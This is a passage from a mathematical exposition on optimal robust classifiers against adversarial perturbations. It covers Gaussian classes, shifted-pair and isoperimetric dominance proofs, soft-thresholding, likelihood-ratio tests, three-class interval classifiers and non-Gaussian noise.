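For the pair shifted by z, the likelihood ratio p₋/p₊ is exp(−2 w·x). By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best tests for this pair answer +1 when w·x > c and −1 otherwise. Their errors on the shifted pair are

Φ(c/m − m) on class +1 and Φ(−c/m − m) on class −1.

The remaining step is to show that the full adversary harms these tests no more than the fixed shift does. A perturbation δ affects a threshold test on w·x only through w·δ, so it is enough to show that no δ in B has a larger w·δ than z does.

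Because B is convex, it contains the point a small fraction t of the way from z to any δ in B. Moving from z to this point changes the squared distance above by −2t·w·(δ − z), plus a term of order t². If w·(δ − z) were positive, a small enough t would reduce the distance, but z minimises it over B. So w·δ ≤ w·z for every δ in B.

Expanding the region w·x ≤ c by B therefore gives w·x ≤ c + w·z, which is the same half-space moved by z. Since B is symmetric, expanding the half-space for the answer +1 moves it by −z. The threshold rule's robust errors thus equal its errors on the shifted pair, and the lower bound is exact.

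Applying the trade-off inequality to the shifted pair gives, for every classifier,

Φ⁻¹(robust error on +1) + Φ⁻¹(robust error on −1) ≥ −2m,

with equality for thresholds on w·x. For any classifier, then, some threshold on w·x has robust errors that are no larger on either class. To minimise the robust risk, take the Bayes threshold for the shifted pair, c = q/2. The formula found earlier for Euclidean perturbations then gives the smallest robust risk, with the new m in place of ‖μ‖ − ε. If B contains μ, then m = 0 and the two shifted distributions coincide. In that case no classifier can beat the rule that always predicts the more common class.

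Dan and colleagues state the theorem for equally common classes, where c = 0, but the argument works for any class proportions because the two inequalities at the start hold for each class separately. The result also applies to any classifier.

### Soft-thresholding

Suppose that the adversary may change each coordinate by up to ε, as in many attacks on images. Mathematicians call this an ℓ∞ perturbation. If Σ = I, the minimisation splits into one small problem per coordinate, and z takes as much of μᵢ as the limit allows. What is left is

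wᵢ = μᵢ − ε if μᵢ > ε, wᵢ = μᵢ + ε if μᵢ < −ε, and wᵢ = 0 otherwise.

The best robust classifier ignores every coordinate whose class means the adversary could swap and gives the remaining coordinates less weight, an operation statisticians call soft-thresholding. In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, the robust rule likewise drops the many weak features and keeps the strong one.

Dobriban and colleagues derive this rule, including the threshold q/2, but for general μ they claim only that it is the best linear classifier. They prove it is optimal among all classifiers when μ has a single non-zero coordinate, and call removing that restriction "highly nontrivial in general". The shifted-pair argument, which takes a few lines, proves the rule optimal among all classifiers without that restriction.

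The harm an ℓ∞ adversary does depends on how the difference between the classes is spread over the coordinates. Dan and colleagues compare two problems in d dimensions with ε = 6/√d. In one, every coordinate of μ equals 6/√d. In the other, the first coordinate is 6 and the rest are zero. Without an adversary, the best error on both problems is about one in a billion for equally common classes. With the adversary, every classifier has a robust risk of at least one half on the first problem, because the permitted perturbation can cancel μ completely. On the second, m is 6 − 6/√d, so when d = 10,000 the best robust risk is still below two in a billion.

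An adversary with a limit on the sum of the absolute changes (an ℓ1 perturbation) has the opposite effect. The best z reduces the largest coordinates of μ to a common level k, chosen so that the reductions add up to ε, and leaves the smaller ones unchanged. The best weights are therefore the coordinates of μ capped at k. This adversary does most damage by concentrating on a few strong features, so the best rule gives those features less weight.

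### Features with unequal spread

With a Euclidean adversary and a general Σ, the best weights also change direction. If B does not contain μ, then z lies on the surface of the ball and w points the same way as z, so z = a·w for some positive number a. Substituting this into the definition of w gives

w = (Σ + aI)⁻¹μ,

where a is whatever value gives z length ε. These are the weights that would be best without an adversary if every feature had extra variance a. For small ε, the weights are close to the ordinary Σ⁻¹μ. As ε approaches ‖μ‖, their direction approaches that of μ, so the spread of the individual features no longer matters.

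Consider two independent features and equally common classes. The first feature has mean ±1 and standard deviation 1, and the second has mean ±0.3 and standard deviation 0.1. The second is the better predictor, and the Bayes classifier gives it 30 times the weight of the first and errs on 0.08% of inputs. But a perturbation of length ε = 0.3 can remove nearly all of the second feature's signal, which raises the Bayes classifier's robust risk to 37.7%. The best robust rule gives the second feature only about 2.5 times the weight of the first and has a robust risk of 18.0%.

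The formulas use Σ⁻¹, so they do not apply directly when some coordinates are always zero. Dobriban and colleagues prove that a classifier for such data loses nothing by ignoring those coordinates, whatever the distribution of the others. They state this for every norm, but the proof requires that a permitted perturbation stay permitted when its changes to the ignored coordinates are set to zero. This is true of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ but not of every norm.

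### What isoperimetry adds

For round classes and a Euclidean adversary, the isoperimetric proof gives a stronger conclusion than the shifted-pair proof, because it finds one threshold that dominates a given classifier at every radius. The shifted-pair proof finds a threshold for one radius at a time. For example, for the earlier classifier that outputs +1 only between 0 and 3, the shifted-pair proof allows a threshold of 0.15 at ε = 0.5, but this threshold is too high to dominate that classifier without an adversary.

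For ℓ∞ perturbations, the best weights themselves depend on the radius. Suppose that the classes are equally common, Σ = I, and μ has one coordinate equal to 2 and a hundred coordinates equal to 0.2. The error of a linear rule with threshold 0 is

Φ(−(w·μ − ε·Σ|wᵢ|)/‖w‖),

because an ℓ∞ adversary can change w·x by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The table compares the best rule at each radius with two fixed rules.

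| Radius ε | Best robust risk | Weights μ (the Bayes classifier) | Large coordinate only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| 0.2 | 3.6% | 10.2% | 3.6% |
| 0.3 | 4.5% | 31.0% | 4.5% |

Only the Bayes classifier minimizes standard risk, apart from changes on a set of probability zero, so no classifier is best at both ε = 0 and ε = 0.2. Unlike a Euclidean adversary with ε below ‖μ‖, an ℓ∞ adversary can therefore make standard and robust risk conflict even when round classes are equally common.

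This also affects learning. According to Dan and colleagues, an earlier method by Schmidt and colleagues estimates μ from the training examples and uses the estimate as the weights. With more data, these weights approach μ, so the method's robust risk generally levels off above the optimum. Dan and colleagues' method estimates both μ and Σ, solves the minimisation for z with these estimates, and approaches the best robust rule.

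The isoperimetric proof does not extend to most of these cases. It requires the half-spaces that gain the least probability under expansion to be the ones that the Neyman-Pearson lemma selects, whose boundaries are perpendicular to Σ⁻¹μ. For ℓ∞ perturbations of round classes, the half-spaces that gain the least have boundaries perpendicular to a coordinate axis. These match the Neyman-Pearson half-spaces only if μ has a single non-zero coordinate, which is the case that Dobriban and colleagues could prove for all classifiers.

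For Euclidean perturbations and a general Σ, the half-spaces that gain the least are perpendicular to the direction in which the data vary most, where a step of length ε covers the smallest fraction of a standard deviation. Dobriban and colleagues' extension to this setting instead assumes that μ lies in the direction of least variance, because their proof uses Σ^½ where it should use Σ^−½. The rule they derive is nevertheless nearly right. If μ is any eigenvector of Σ, with eigenvalue λ, the shifted-pair proof gives the optimal rule

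answer +1 when x·μ·(1 − ε/‖μ‖) > λq/2,

where they print √λ in place of λ.

### Estimating the perturbation along with the class

The best robust rule is designed for an adversary that always uses the full permitted perturbation, so it is needlessly conservative when the actual attack is weaker. Puranik, Madhow and Pedarsani (2021), in *Generalized Likelihood Ratio Test for Adversarially Robust Hypothesis Testing*, study a rule meant to adapt to the actual attack. This rule, the generalised likelihood-ratio test, treats the perturbation as an unknown to be estimated. For each class, it finds the permitted perturbation that makes the observed input most probable, then chooses the class with the higher resulting probability.

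For Gaussian classes with Σ = I, this means measuring how far the input is from each class centre after allowing for the most helpful perturbation. With an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the test answers +1 when

‖g(x + μ)‖² > ‖g(x − μ)‖²,

where g soft-thresholds each coordinate at ε. The best robust rule soft-thresholds μ once and for all, so it discards weak coordinates even if nobody attacks them. The generalised test soft-thresholds the differences between the input and the two centres, so every coordinate can still contribute.

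With a Euclidean limit ε < ‖μ‖, the generalised test picks the nearer centre, because subtracting the same ε from both distances does not change which is smaller. This is the best robust rule when the classes are equally common. With an ℓ∞ limit, the test generally has a curved boundary. By the shifted-pair theorem, it cannot beat the soft-thresholded linear rule against a full-strength attack, so it can only have an advantage against weaker attacks.

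Puranik and colleagues find the worst attack on the test. For class +1, it lowers each coordinate with positive μᵢ by ε and raises each coordinate with negative μᵢ by ε. For class −1 it does the reverse. To see why, suppose that μᵢ is positive. The contribution of coordinate i to the evidence for class +1 is

g(xᵢ + μᵢ)² − g(xᵢ − μᵢ)².

Its slope in xᵢ is 2g(xᵢ + μᵢ) − 2g(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is never negative because g never decreases. The adversary therefore does best by lowering xᵢ as far as possible, whatever the other coordinates are, so seeing the input gives no advantage over knowing only its class.

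This attack harms the generalised test through the coordinates where μᵢ is smaller than ε. Subtracting ε pushes the mean of such a coordinate past zero, so on average the coordinate favours the wrong class. The generalised test still counts these coordinates, but they cannot harm the linear rule because it gives them no weight.

### When does the generalised test match the best robust rule?

Puranik and colleagues approximate the test's error by treating the total evidence, a sum over coordinates, as normally distributed. Let σ be the standard deviation of the data in each coordinate, and let t = 2(|μᵢ| − ε). When the noise is low, a coordinate with positive t contributes roughly t² + 2tN under the worst attack, where N is the noise in that coordinate. Adding these contributions gives an error of

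Φ(−√(Σ(|μᵢ| − ε)²)/σ), summed over the coordinates with |μᵢ| > ε,

which equals the smallest possible robust risk. The coordinates with |μᵢ| < ε contribute about −N² at worst, and this vanishes as the noise does.

The match depends on low noise, and having many coordinates is not enough. Puranik and colleagues also give an error bound that falls exponentially with the number of coordinates at any noise level, but it fails if the evidence favours the wrong class on average. That happens in one of their own simulation settings, where σ = 1, ε = 1 and μ has 20 coordinates, two equal to 1.1 and eighteen equal to 0.9. The table shows the errors for attacks that change each coordinate by 0, 0.5 or 1. The figures for the generalised test come from the normal approximation, and those for the two linear rules are exact.

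| Change per coordinate | Nearest centre | Soft-thresholded linear rule | Generalised test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002% | 6.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 2.9% | 19.8% | 5% |
| 1 | 63.3% | 44.4% | 62% |

Puranik and colleagues use this setting to show the advantage of the generalised test under weak attacks. It does much better there than the soft-thresholded rule, which uses only two of the twenty coordinates. But choosing the nearest centre, with no defence, does better still under the two weaker attacks and about as badly under the strongest. With 10,000 coordinates in the same proportions, the generalised test would be wrong almost every time under a full-strength attack, while the soft-thresholded rule would err on about 0.1% of inputs.

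A second setting, with ten coordinates and σ = 0.5, suits the generalised test better. One coordinate of μ equals 2 and the other nine equal 0.5. Under the full attack with ε = 1, the nearest-centre rule errs on 57.9% of inputs, the generalised test on about 9%, and the soft-thresholded rule on 2.3%. At half strength, the errors are 0.8%, about 0.2% and 0.1% respectively. The generalised test is a reasonable compromise for a designer who does not know how strong the attack will be, although the soft-thresholded rule is better against both attacks here.

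The main advantage of the generalised test is that it is easy to write down for problems where nobody knows the best robust rule. Its guarantee is weak because it has no counterpart to the dominance result, and whether it beats a given linear rule depends on the noise, the strength of the attack and the sizes of the coordinates of μ.

### Random perturbations

Probabilistic robustness relaxes the worst-case requirement in another way, by tolerating a few perturbations that cause a wrong answer. It counts an input as an error only if a randomly drawn perturbation causes a wrong answer with probability greater than some tolerance ρ. Setting ρ = 0 recovers the worst-case requirement, except that perturbations with a combined probability of zero are ignored.

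Suppose the classes are spherical Gaussians, perturbations are drawn uniformly from the Euclidean ball of radius ε, and ρ is less than one half. Let r be the distance such that a random perturbation moves an input by more than r in a given direction with probability ρ. A threshold rule then fails on an input exactly when the input is on the wrong side of the boundary, or on the right side but less than r from it. It therefore makes the same errors as it would against a worst-case adversary with radius r.

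In high dimensions, r is much smaller than ε because a random perturbation is nearly at right angles to any given direction. At a tolerance of 1%, r is 0.98ε in one dimension, 0.88ε in three, 0.23ε in 100 and 0.042ε in 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image.

The Neyman-Pearson lemma implies that a more complicated classifier cannot exploit the tolerance, for example by using thin or scattered regions that random perturbations rarely hit. Suppose a classifier is probabilistically robust at x with the answer +1 and at y with the answer −1. Its region S₊ then fills at least 1 − ρ of the ball around x and at most ρ of the ball around y. So the classifier is a test that distinguishes random points of one ball from random points of the other, with both error rates at most ρ.

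For any such test, the two errors add up to at least the share of each ball that lies in the overlap. If x and y are a distance h apart, the overlap consists of two equal caps, and each cap's share of a ball is the probability that a random perturbation moves more than h/2 in a given direction. This probability is therefore at most ρ, so h is at least 2r.

The inputs where the classifier is robustly +1 are thus at least 2r from those where it is robustly −1. Let a new classifier answer −1 within r of the second group and +1 everywhere else. No perturbation shorter than r can make it wrong on a class +1 input from the first group or a class −1 input from the second, so its worst-case errors at any radius below r are no larger than the original classifier's probabilistic errors. By the dominance lemma, some threshold rule does at least as well as the new classifier at all these radii and, by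 continuity, at r itself. So for Gaussian classes, threshold rules dominate every classifier under probabilistic robustness too.

The best threshold on the position x·μ/‖μ‖ is q/(2(‖μ‖ − r)) if r < ‖μ‖. In the earlier example with ‖μ‖ = 1, π = 0.2 and ε = 0.5, a tolerance of 1% in 3,072 dimensions gives a threshold of 0.71, just above the Bayes threshold of 0.69. Probabilistic robustness therefore lowers standard accuracy by almost nothing here, but it also gives almost no protection against an adversary who searches for the bad perturbations. The worst-case robust risk is 0.207 at this threshold and 0.208 for the Bayes classifier.

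## Does dominance survive a third class?

With two classes, the adversary has only one useful direction in which to push an input across a boundary. With a third class between the other two, it can push inputs from the middle class towards either neighbour. Dobriban and colleagues study the simplest such case and show that threshold rules still dominate a large family of classifiers, but not all classifiers.

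### Three classes on a line

The classes −1, 0 and +1 have distributions P₋, P₀ and P₊ and proportions π₋, π₀ and π₊. Each distribution is a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in every direction, and the three centres lie on a straight line. An input's position is now its coordinate along that line. Class 0 is centred at 0, and the outer classes −1 and +1 are centred at −a and b, where a and b are positive.

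A linear interval classifier has two thresholds, c₋ ≤ c₊. It predicts −1 at positions at or below c₋, +1 at positions at or above c₊, and 0 in between. If the thresholds are equal, it never predicts 0. The classifier with the smallest standard risk has this form because the likelihood ratio of any two classes depends only on the position.

Against a Euclidean adversary of radius ε, a linear interval classifier has these robust errors:

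- Φ(−c₋ + ε − a) on class −1;
- Φ(c₊ + ε − b) on class +1;
- Φ(c₋ + ε) + Φ(ε − c₊) on class 0 if the thresholds are at least 2ε apart, and 1 otherwise.

If the thresholds are less than 2ε apart, every input between them lies within ε of one of them, so the adversary can cause every class 0 input to be misclassified. We assume from here on that ε is less than both a/2 and b/2. Dobriban and colleagues prove that, for larger ε, some rule that predicts only two of the three classes does at least as well as any linear interval classifier.

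### The classifiers that linear intervals dominate

Take any classifier with decision regions S₋, S₀ and S₊. As in the two-class proof, replace the outer regions with half-spaces. Let H₋ contain all positions up to c₋ and H₊ all positions from c₊ upwards, and choose the thresholds so that

P₋(H₋) = P₋(S₋) and P₊(H₊) = P₊(S₊).

These thresholds define a linear interval classifier only if c₋ ≤ c₊. To show that this inequality holds, we treat class −1 as the null hypothesis and class 0 as the alternative, and count any answer other than −1 as a rejection. The rule that rejects outside H₋ is a likelihood-ratio test with the same level as the original classifier. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, it has at least as much power, so P₀(H₋) ≤ P₀(S₋). The same argument for class +1 gives P₀(H₊) ≤ P₀(S₊).

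The regions S₋ and S₊ do not overlap, so their probabilities under P₀ sum to at most 1. The probabilities of H₋ and H₊ therefore also sum to at most 1. Two half-spaces that face in opposite directions can satisfy this only if they do not overlap, so c₋ ≤ c₊. The lemma rules out an overlap between the half-spaces here, whereas in the two-class proof it ruled out a gap.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality completes the proof for the outer classes. The error region for class −1 is everything outside S₋. The linear interval classifier replaces this region with a half-space of equal probability under P₋. Among all sets with that probability, a half-space gains the least probability when expanded. The same argument applies to class +1.

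The error region for class 0 is S₋ and S₊ together. Since H₋ and H₊ have no more probability under P₀ than S₋ and S₊, isoperimetry gives

P₀((H₋ ∪ H₊) + B_ε) ≤ P₀(H₋ + B_ε) + P₀(H₊ + B_ε) ≤ P₀(S₋ + B_ε) + P₀(S₊ + B_ε).

The left side is the new classifier's robust error on class 0. The right side equals the original classifier's robust error if the expanded regions S₋ + B_ε and S₊ + B_ε do not overlap, which is true when S₋ and S₊ are more than 2ε apart. This condition is unnecessary for a classifier that never predicts 0, because its error on class 0 is 1.

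Dobriban and colleagues call classifiers that meet one of these two conditions "ignore/separate" classifiers. For each of them, some linear interval classifier has a robust error that is no larger on any of the three classes. The same thresholds work at every smaller radius because they do not depend on ε.

The proof fails for other classifiers because the sum on the right counts the overlap of the expanded regions twice, while the robust error counts it once. The new classifier still does at least as well on the outer classes, but its error on class 0 may be larger by up to the probability of the overlap. Without an adversary, the regions don't expand or overlap, so linear interval classifiers dominate every classifier in standard error.

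### A classifier that no linear interval classifier dominates

Dobriban and colleagues give an example on a line with outer centres at −1 and 1 and ε = 0.3. Half of the inputs belong to class 0 and a quarter to each outer class. The classifier answers

- −1 when x < 1;
- +1 when 1 ≤ x < 2.15;
- 0 when 2.15 ≤ x < 4;
- +1 when x ≥ 4.

The classifier's output changes directly from −1 to +1 at x = 1, so it is not an ignore/separate classifier. The adversary can cause errors on class −1 inputs above 0.7, class 0 inputs below 2.45 or above 3.7, and class +1 inputs below 1.3 or between 1.85 and 4.3. The robust errors are 0.0446 on class −1, 0.9930 on class 0 and 0.8151 on class +1.

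No linear interval classifier does as well as the example on all three classes. To do as well on class −1, it needs c₋ ≥ 1.000, and to do as well on class +1, it needs c₊ ≤ 1.597. The thresholds are then at most 0.597 apart, less than the 0.6 needed to protect any input of class 0, so its robust error on class 0 is 1, compared with 0.9930 for the example.

The example is still a poor classifier. Its robust risk is 0.711, and the best linear interval classifier, with thresholds at about ±2.23, has a robust risk of 0.495. (Always answering 0 would give 0.5.)

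| Classifier | Robust error on −1 | Robust error on 0 | Robust error on +1 | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 4.5% | 99.3% | 81.5% | 0.711 |
| Single threshold at 1 | 4.5% | 100% | 61.8% | 0.666 |
| Thresholds at ±2.23 | 93.7% | 5.3% | 93.7% | 0.495 |
| Random mixture | 3.8% | 99.0% | 69.5% | 0.678 |

A classifier is not dominated if every linear interval classifier does worse on at least one class. To show that linear interval classifiers are not optimal, it would also need a lower risk than all of them for some set of class proportions. The example cannot do this. The last row of the table gives a mixture that uses a single threshold at 1.2 with probability 99% and otherwise predicts 0 for every input. Its average error is lower than the example's on all three classes, so its risk is lower for any class proportions. That risk is an average of the risks of two linear interval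 classifiers, so at least one of them also has a lower risk than the example.

### Why the best thresholds jump

The best linear interval classifier either never predicts class 0 or keeps its thresholds more than 2ε apart. If the thresholds are closer than that but not equal, an adversary can make the classifier misclassify every class 0 input, so predicting 0 only causes errors on the outer classes. Making the thresholds equal then lowers the robust risk.

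If the classifier ignores class 0, the best single threshold is the robust threshold for the two outer classes,

c = (b − a)/2 + ln(π₋/π₊)/(a + b − 2ε).

If it keeps class 0, each threshold is the robust one for two neighbouring classes:

c₋ = −a/2 − ln(π₀/π₋)/(a − 2ε) and c₊ = b/2 + ln(π₀/π₊)/(b − 2ε).

Dobriban and colleagues prove that, if the outer classes stay in the same ratio, ignoring class 0 is better when its share is below a single cutoff, and keeping it is better above that cutoff. At the cutoff, the two options have equal robust risk but very different thresholds.

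In their illustration, the outer centres are at ±1, ε = 0.4 and class +1 is 1.44 times as common as class −1. The best thresholds jump when the share of class 0 rises from 42.00% to 42.01%. The table gives the proportion of each class that the best linear interval classifier gets right despite the adversary.

| Share of class 0 | Thresholds | Correct on −1 | Correct on 0 | Correct on +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
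| 42.00% | both at −0.30 | 61.6% | 0% | 81.7% |
| 42.01% | −3.35 and 1.52 | 0.3% | 86.8% | 17.8% |

The robust risk is about 0.574 in both rows. A tiny change in the class proportions can therefore change which classes the best classifier protects while hardly affecting the average risk. Without an adversary, the best classifier does not jump, because the two thresholds meet at the cutoff and separate gradually beyond it.

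The adversary also raises the share of examples the middle class must have before it is worth predicting. With equally common outer classes at ±1, that share is 23.3% without an adversary and about 41.5% at ε = 0.3.

### Is the best linear interval classifier the best of all?

Dobriban and colleagues conjecture that the best linear interval classifier has the smallest robust risk of any classifier. They prove two parts of this. The dominance result shows that it is the best of all ignore/separate classifiers, whatever the class proportions. They also show that it is the best of all classifiers when class 0 is rare enough, namely when π₀ is at most √(π₋π₊) times

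exp(−(a − ε)(b − ε)/2 − [(b − a)/(a + b − 2ε)]·½ln(π₊/π₋)).

The second proof extends the shifted-pair method to three classes. The adversary moves both outer classes inwards by ε and leaves class 0 alone. Under the condition above, the best classifier for the moved classes never outputs 0, and its error on them equals its robust risk on the original classes, so no classifier can have a smaller robust risk. With equally common outer classes at ±1 and ε = 0.3, the proof covers shares of class 0 up to 28.1%, well below the 41.5% cutoff.

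Other shifts of the three centres do not close the gap. As a counterexample, Dobriban and colleagues take these same centres and radius with three equally common classes. They compare a robust risk of about 0.56 for the best linear interval classifier with a bound of 0.49 on the standard risk that any shift can force. But 0.56 is the lowest robust risk only among classifiers that sometimes predict class 0. Never predicting class 0 lowers it to 0.495. Their conclusion still holds, because 0.495 is slightly above the unrounded bound of 0.491.

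The method fails because a shift moves every input of class 0 in the same direction, whereas the real adversary can push inputs on the left further left and inputs on the right further right. Adversaries of this more flexible kind are part of a general theory. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022), in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, show that an optimal transport problem yields both the best robust classifier and the best strategy for the adversary, for any number of classes. (For discrete datasets, *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-Class Classification* gives lower bounds on the robust loss.)

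A simple stretch of class 0 is enough for both examples with ε = 0.3. The adversary moves the outer classes inwards by 0.3, sends each class 0 input x between −1 and 1 to 1.3x, and moves the other class 0 inputs outwards by 0.3. No input moves more than 0.3.

If the classes are equally common, class 0 is now not the most probable class at any point. Between −1.3 and 1.3 its density is at most 0.307, while that of the nearer outer class is at least 0.312, and beyond that range the nearer outer class also has the higher density. Every classifier therefore errs on at least 49.5% of the moved inputs, which is the robust risk of ignoring class 0. If half of the inputs belong to class 0, as in the earlier example, class 0 is the most probable class exactly between −2.23 and 2.23. The smallest possible error is again 49.5%, and the thresholds at ±2.23 attain it. In both cases, no classifier has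 a lower robust risk than the best linear interval classifier.

### A proof of the conjecture

The conjecture was still unproved when Dobriban and colleagues published their journal version in 2023, and no proof or refutation appears to have been published as of December 2026. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) credits them with the optimal robust classifier for "two or three classes", but for three classes they had proved only the two partial results. The rest of the conjecture can be proved by using a stretch chosen to fit the class proportions.

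Suppose π₀ is at the cutoff, where the classifier that ignores class 0 and uses the threshold c has the same robust risk as the one that keeps class 0 and uses the thresholds c₋ and c₊. Let the adversary move both outer classes inwards by ε. Let f₋ and f₊ be the densities of the shifted classes, each multiplied by its class proportion, and let g be the larger of the two at each point, which is f₋ to the left of c and f₊ to the right.

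Keeping class 0 instead of ignoring it prevents errors on the class 0 inputs between c₋ + ε and c₊ − ε. It causes errors on the moved outer inputs between c₋ and c₊ that the single threshold would have classified correctly. At the cutoff the gain equals the loss:

π₀·P₀(c₋ + ε < position < c₊ − ε) = ∫ g(y) dy, from c₋ to c₊.

The adversary can therefore spread these class 0 inputs over the interval from c₋ to c₊, keeping their order, so that their density times π₀ equals g. It pushes all other class 0 inputs outwards by ε.

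After these moves, class 0 ties with the more probable outer class everywhere between c₋ and c₊, and outside that interval an outer class is more probable than class 0. Both linear interval classifiers therefore have the lowest possible error on the moved inputs, and for each of them this error equals its robust risk. No classifier's robust risk can be lower than its error on the moved inputs, so both have the lowest possible robust risk.

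The same moves work at other values of π₀. A smaller π₀ breaks the ties in favour of the outer classes, so ignoring class 0 is optimal. A larger π₀ breaks them in favour of class 0 and slightly widens the region where class 0 is the most probable class, which then ends exactly at the new values of c₋ and c₊.

It remains to check that the spreading moves no input by more than ε. An input at position x moves too far to the right only if the integral

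∫ [π₀·p₀(t) − g(t + ε)] dt, from x to c₊ − ε,

is negative, where p₀ is the density of the positions in class 0. Just to the left of c₊ − ε the integrand is positive, and further left it changes sign at most once. As x moves left, the integral therefore rises from zero and may later fall, so its smallest value is at one end of the range. At the left end, x = c₋ + ε, it equals the integral of g from c₋ to c₋ + 2ε, which is positive. The integral is never negative, and the mirror image of this argument covers moves to the left.

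The proof also requires c to lie between c₋ and c₊. This is obvious if the outer classes are equally common and equally far from the middle. In general, if c were less than c₋, we could stretch the interval from c₋ + ε to c₊ − ε evenly onto the interval from c₋ to c₊ and compare π₀·p₀ at each point with f₊ at its image. At both ends f₊ is at least as large, and because the logarithm of the ratio f₊/(π₀·p₀) is concave, the same holds in between. Keeping class 0 would then lose more on the outer classes than it gained, so the two risks could not be equal. The case c > c₊ is the mirror image.

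The conjecture also implies a weaker form of dominance for every classifier. If, for each choice of class proportions, some linear interval classifier is optimal, then a standard convexity argument shows that for any three-class classifier, some random mixture of linear interval classifiers has robust errors no larger on all three classes. The earlier table includes one such mixture. With two classes and ε below half the distance between the centres, a single threshold rule is enough.

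### Other norms and other arrangements

Suppose the adversary may change each coordinate by up to ε, and the class centres are at −μ, 0 and μ. Dobriban and colleagues show that the best linear interval classifier soft-thresholds μ at ε if it ignores class 0 and at 2ε if it keeps it. The level doubles because neighbouring centres are half as far apart as the outer ones. A coordinate of μ between ε and 2ε therefore helps to separate the outer classes but is useless if the classifier must also recognise class 0. When the best classifier switches between ignoring class 0 and keeping it, the coordinates it uses can change as well as its thresholds.

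Much less is known when the centres do not lie on a line. Dobriban and colleagues conjecture that choosing the nearest centre is optimal against a Euclidean adversary when equally common classes are centred at the corners of an equilateral triangle or, more generally, a regular polygon, with one class at each corner. The decision regions are wedges, so the half-space argument does not apply.

Shifting the centres fails too. To reproduce the robust errors of the nearest-centre rule for n classes, the adversary would have to move each centre inwards by ε/sin(π/n), where π ≈ 3.14. This distance is 1.15ε for a triangle and 3.24ε for ten classes, but the adversary can move an input by at most ε. Moves that vary from input to input, like the stretch above, might avoid this limit, but the proof for classes on a line relies on ordering the inputs by position, and points in a plane have no such order.

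## What replaces the half-space for other distributions?

The dominance proof for two Gaussian classes works because the half-spaces that the Neyman-Pearson lemma selects also gain the least probability when they expand. For most other distributions, the likelihood-ratio and expansion criteria select different sets.

### Noise on a line

Suppose x is a single number, equal to μ or −μ plus noise, and the noise has a density f that is symmetric about 0 and positive everywhere. The two criteria agree if the noise is log-concave, meaning ln f is concave. Gaussian noise is log-concave, and so is Laplace noise, f(x) = ½·exp(−|x|), which has heavier tails.

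The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is ln f(x + μ) − ln f(x − μ). Because ln f is concave, its slope never increases, so this difference never increases with x. Every half-line x < s is therefore a most powerful rejection region at its level.

For the expansion, let F be the cumulative distribution function of the noise. A half-line with probability p grows at the rate J(p) = f(F⁻¹(p)). The earlier one-dimensional proof for Gaussians used only three properties of this rate: it is zero at p = 0 and p = 1, symmetric about ½, and concave. De Castro credits Bobkov with showing that J is concave exactly when the noise is log-concave, and Borell with the conclusion that half-lines have the smallest boundary measure. The rest of the dominance proof then goes through with F in place of Φ, and every classifier satisfies

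F⁻¹(α_ε) + F⁻¹(β_ε) ≥ −2(μ − ε).

Threshold rules attain this bound, and for any classifier a single threshold dominates it at every radius.

With Laplace noise and μ = 1, the likelihood ratio equals e² ≈ 7.4 at every x below −1, so the Neyman-Pearson lemma does not favor one region there over another of the same level. Rejecting below −1.30 and rejecting between −2.34 and −1 both have a level of 5% and a β of 63.1%. Against an adversary with ε = 0.5, however, the half-line has robust errors of 8.2% on class +1 and 77.6% on class −1, both lower than the interval's 10.1% and 91.2%.

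The bounded likelihood ratio can also mean that the best robust rule never predicts a rare class. If class +1 makes up 20% of inputs, the best threshold without an adversary is 0.69 for both Laplace and Gaussian noise. With ε = 0.5, the best Gaussian threshold moves to 1.39. For Laplace noise, the ratio after the adversary's shift is at most e ≈ 2.7 in favour of either class, too small to outweigh the 4 to 1 class proportions. The best robust rule therefore always predicts −1, as it does for any ε above 0.31.

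The shifted-pair argument needs weaker assumptions than the isoperimetric one. It covers asymmetric log-concave noise, because the likelihood ratio is still monotone after the two classes move towards each other, but the argument gives a threshold for only one radius at a time. It does not need log-concavity if the classes are equally common and the noise is symmetric with a density that falls with distance from the centre. In that case, the class with the nearer centre after the shift is more probable, so a threshold of 0 is optimal for every ε below μ.

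With heavy tails and unequal classes, a single threshold can be suboptimal even without an adversary. For Cauchy noise, whose density is proportional to 1/(1 + x²), the likelihood ratio approaches 1 as x goes to ±∞. If μ = 1 and class +1 makes up three quarters of inputs, the Bayes classifier predicts −1 only between −3.41 and −0.59.

### More than one dimension

In higher dimensions, half-spaces rarely expand least among sets of equal probability. Rosales (2014), in *Isoperimetric and Stable Sets for Log-Concave Perturbations of Gaussian Measures*, cites a theorem of Bobkov and Udre about independent coordinates that all follow the same symmetric distribution. If every half-space with a boundary perpendicular to a coordinate axis has the smallest boundary measure of any set with the same probability, the distribution must be Gaussian.

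Half-spaces lose this property when the distribution has two independent Laplace coordinates. The half-plane x₁ < 0 and the diagonal half-plane x₁ + x₂ < 0 both have probability 50%. Expanding them by ε = 0.5 raises the first probability to 69.7% but the second to only 66.6%. If the class centres lie on the first axis, the lemma gives half-planes of the first kind, so the isoperimetric proof fails.

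Threshold rules on x₁ still dominate every classifier at each radius below μ. Shifting both classes along the first axis leaves a likelihood ratio that is a monotone function of x₁ alone, and the full adversary harms these rules no more than the shift does. Similarly, for equally common classes with spherically symmetric noise whose density falls with distance from the centre, choosing the nearer centre is optimal against a Euclidean adversary in any dimension. Isoperimetry, though sufficient for dominance, is therefore not necessary.

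Rosales also describes an exception in which isoperimetry still holds. All coordinates are independent and Gaussian except one, whose density is a Gaussian density multiplied by a log-concave function. This factor makes the coordinate more concentrated, for example by ruling out values outside some interval. Half-spaces that do not depend on the altered coordinate still expand least. This is because the new distribution can be obtained by compressing one coordinate of a fully Gaussian distribution, which never increases distances. Expanding a region therefore adds at least as much probability under the new distribution as expanding the corresponding region did under the old one. For half-spaces that do not depend on the compressed coordinate, the two gains are equal. If the class centres differ only in the Gaussian coordinates, both criteria agree and the original dominance lemma holds.

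### Classes with different spreads

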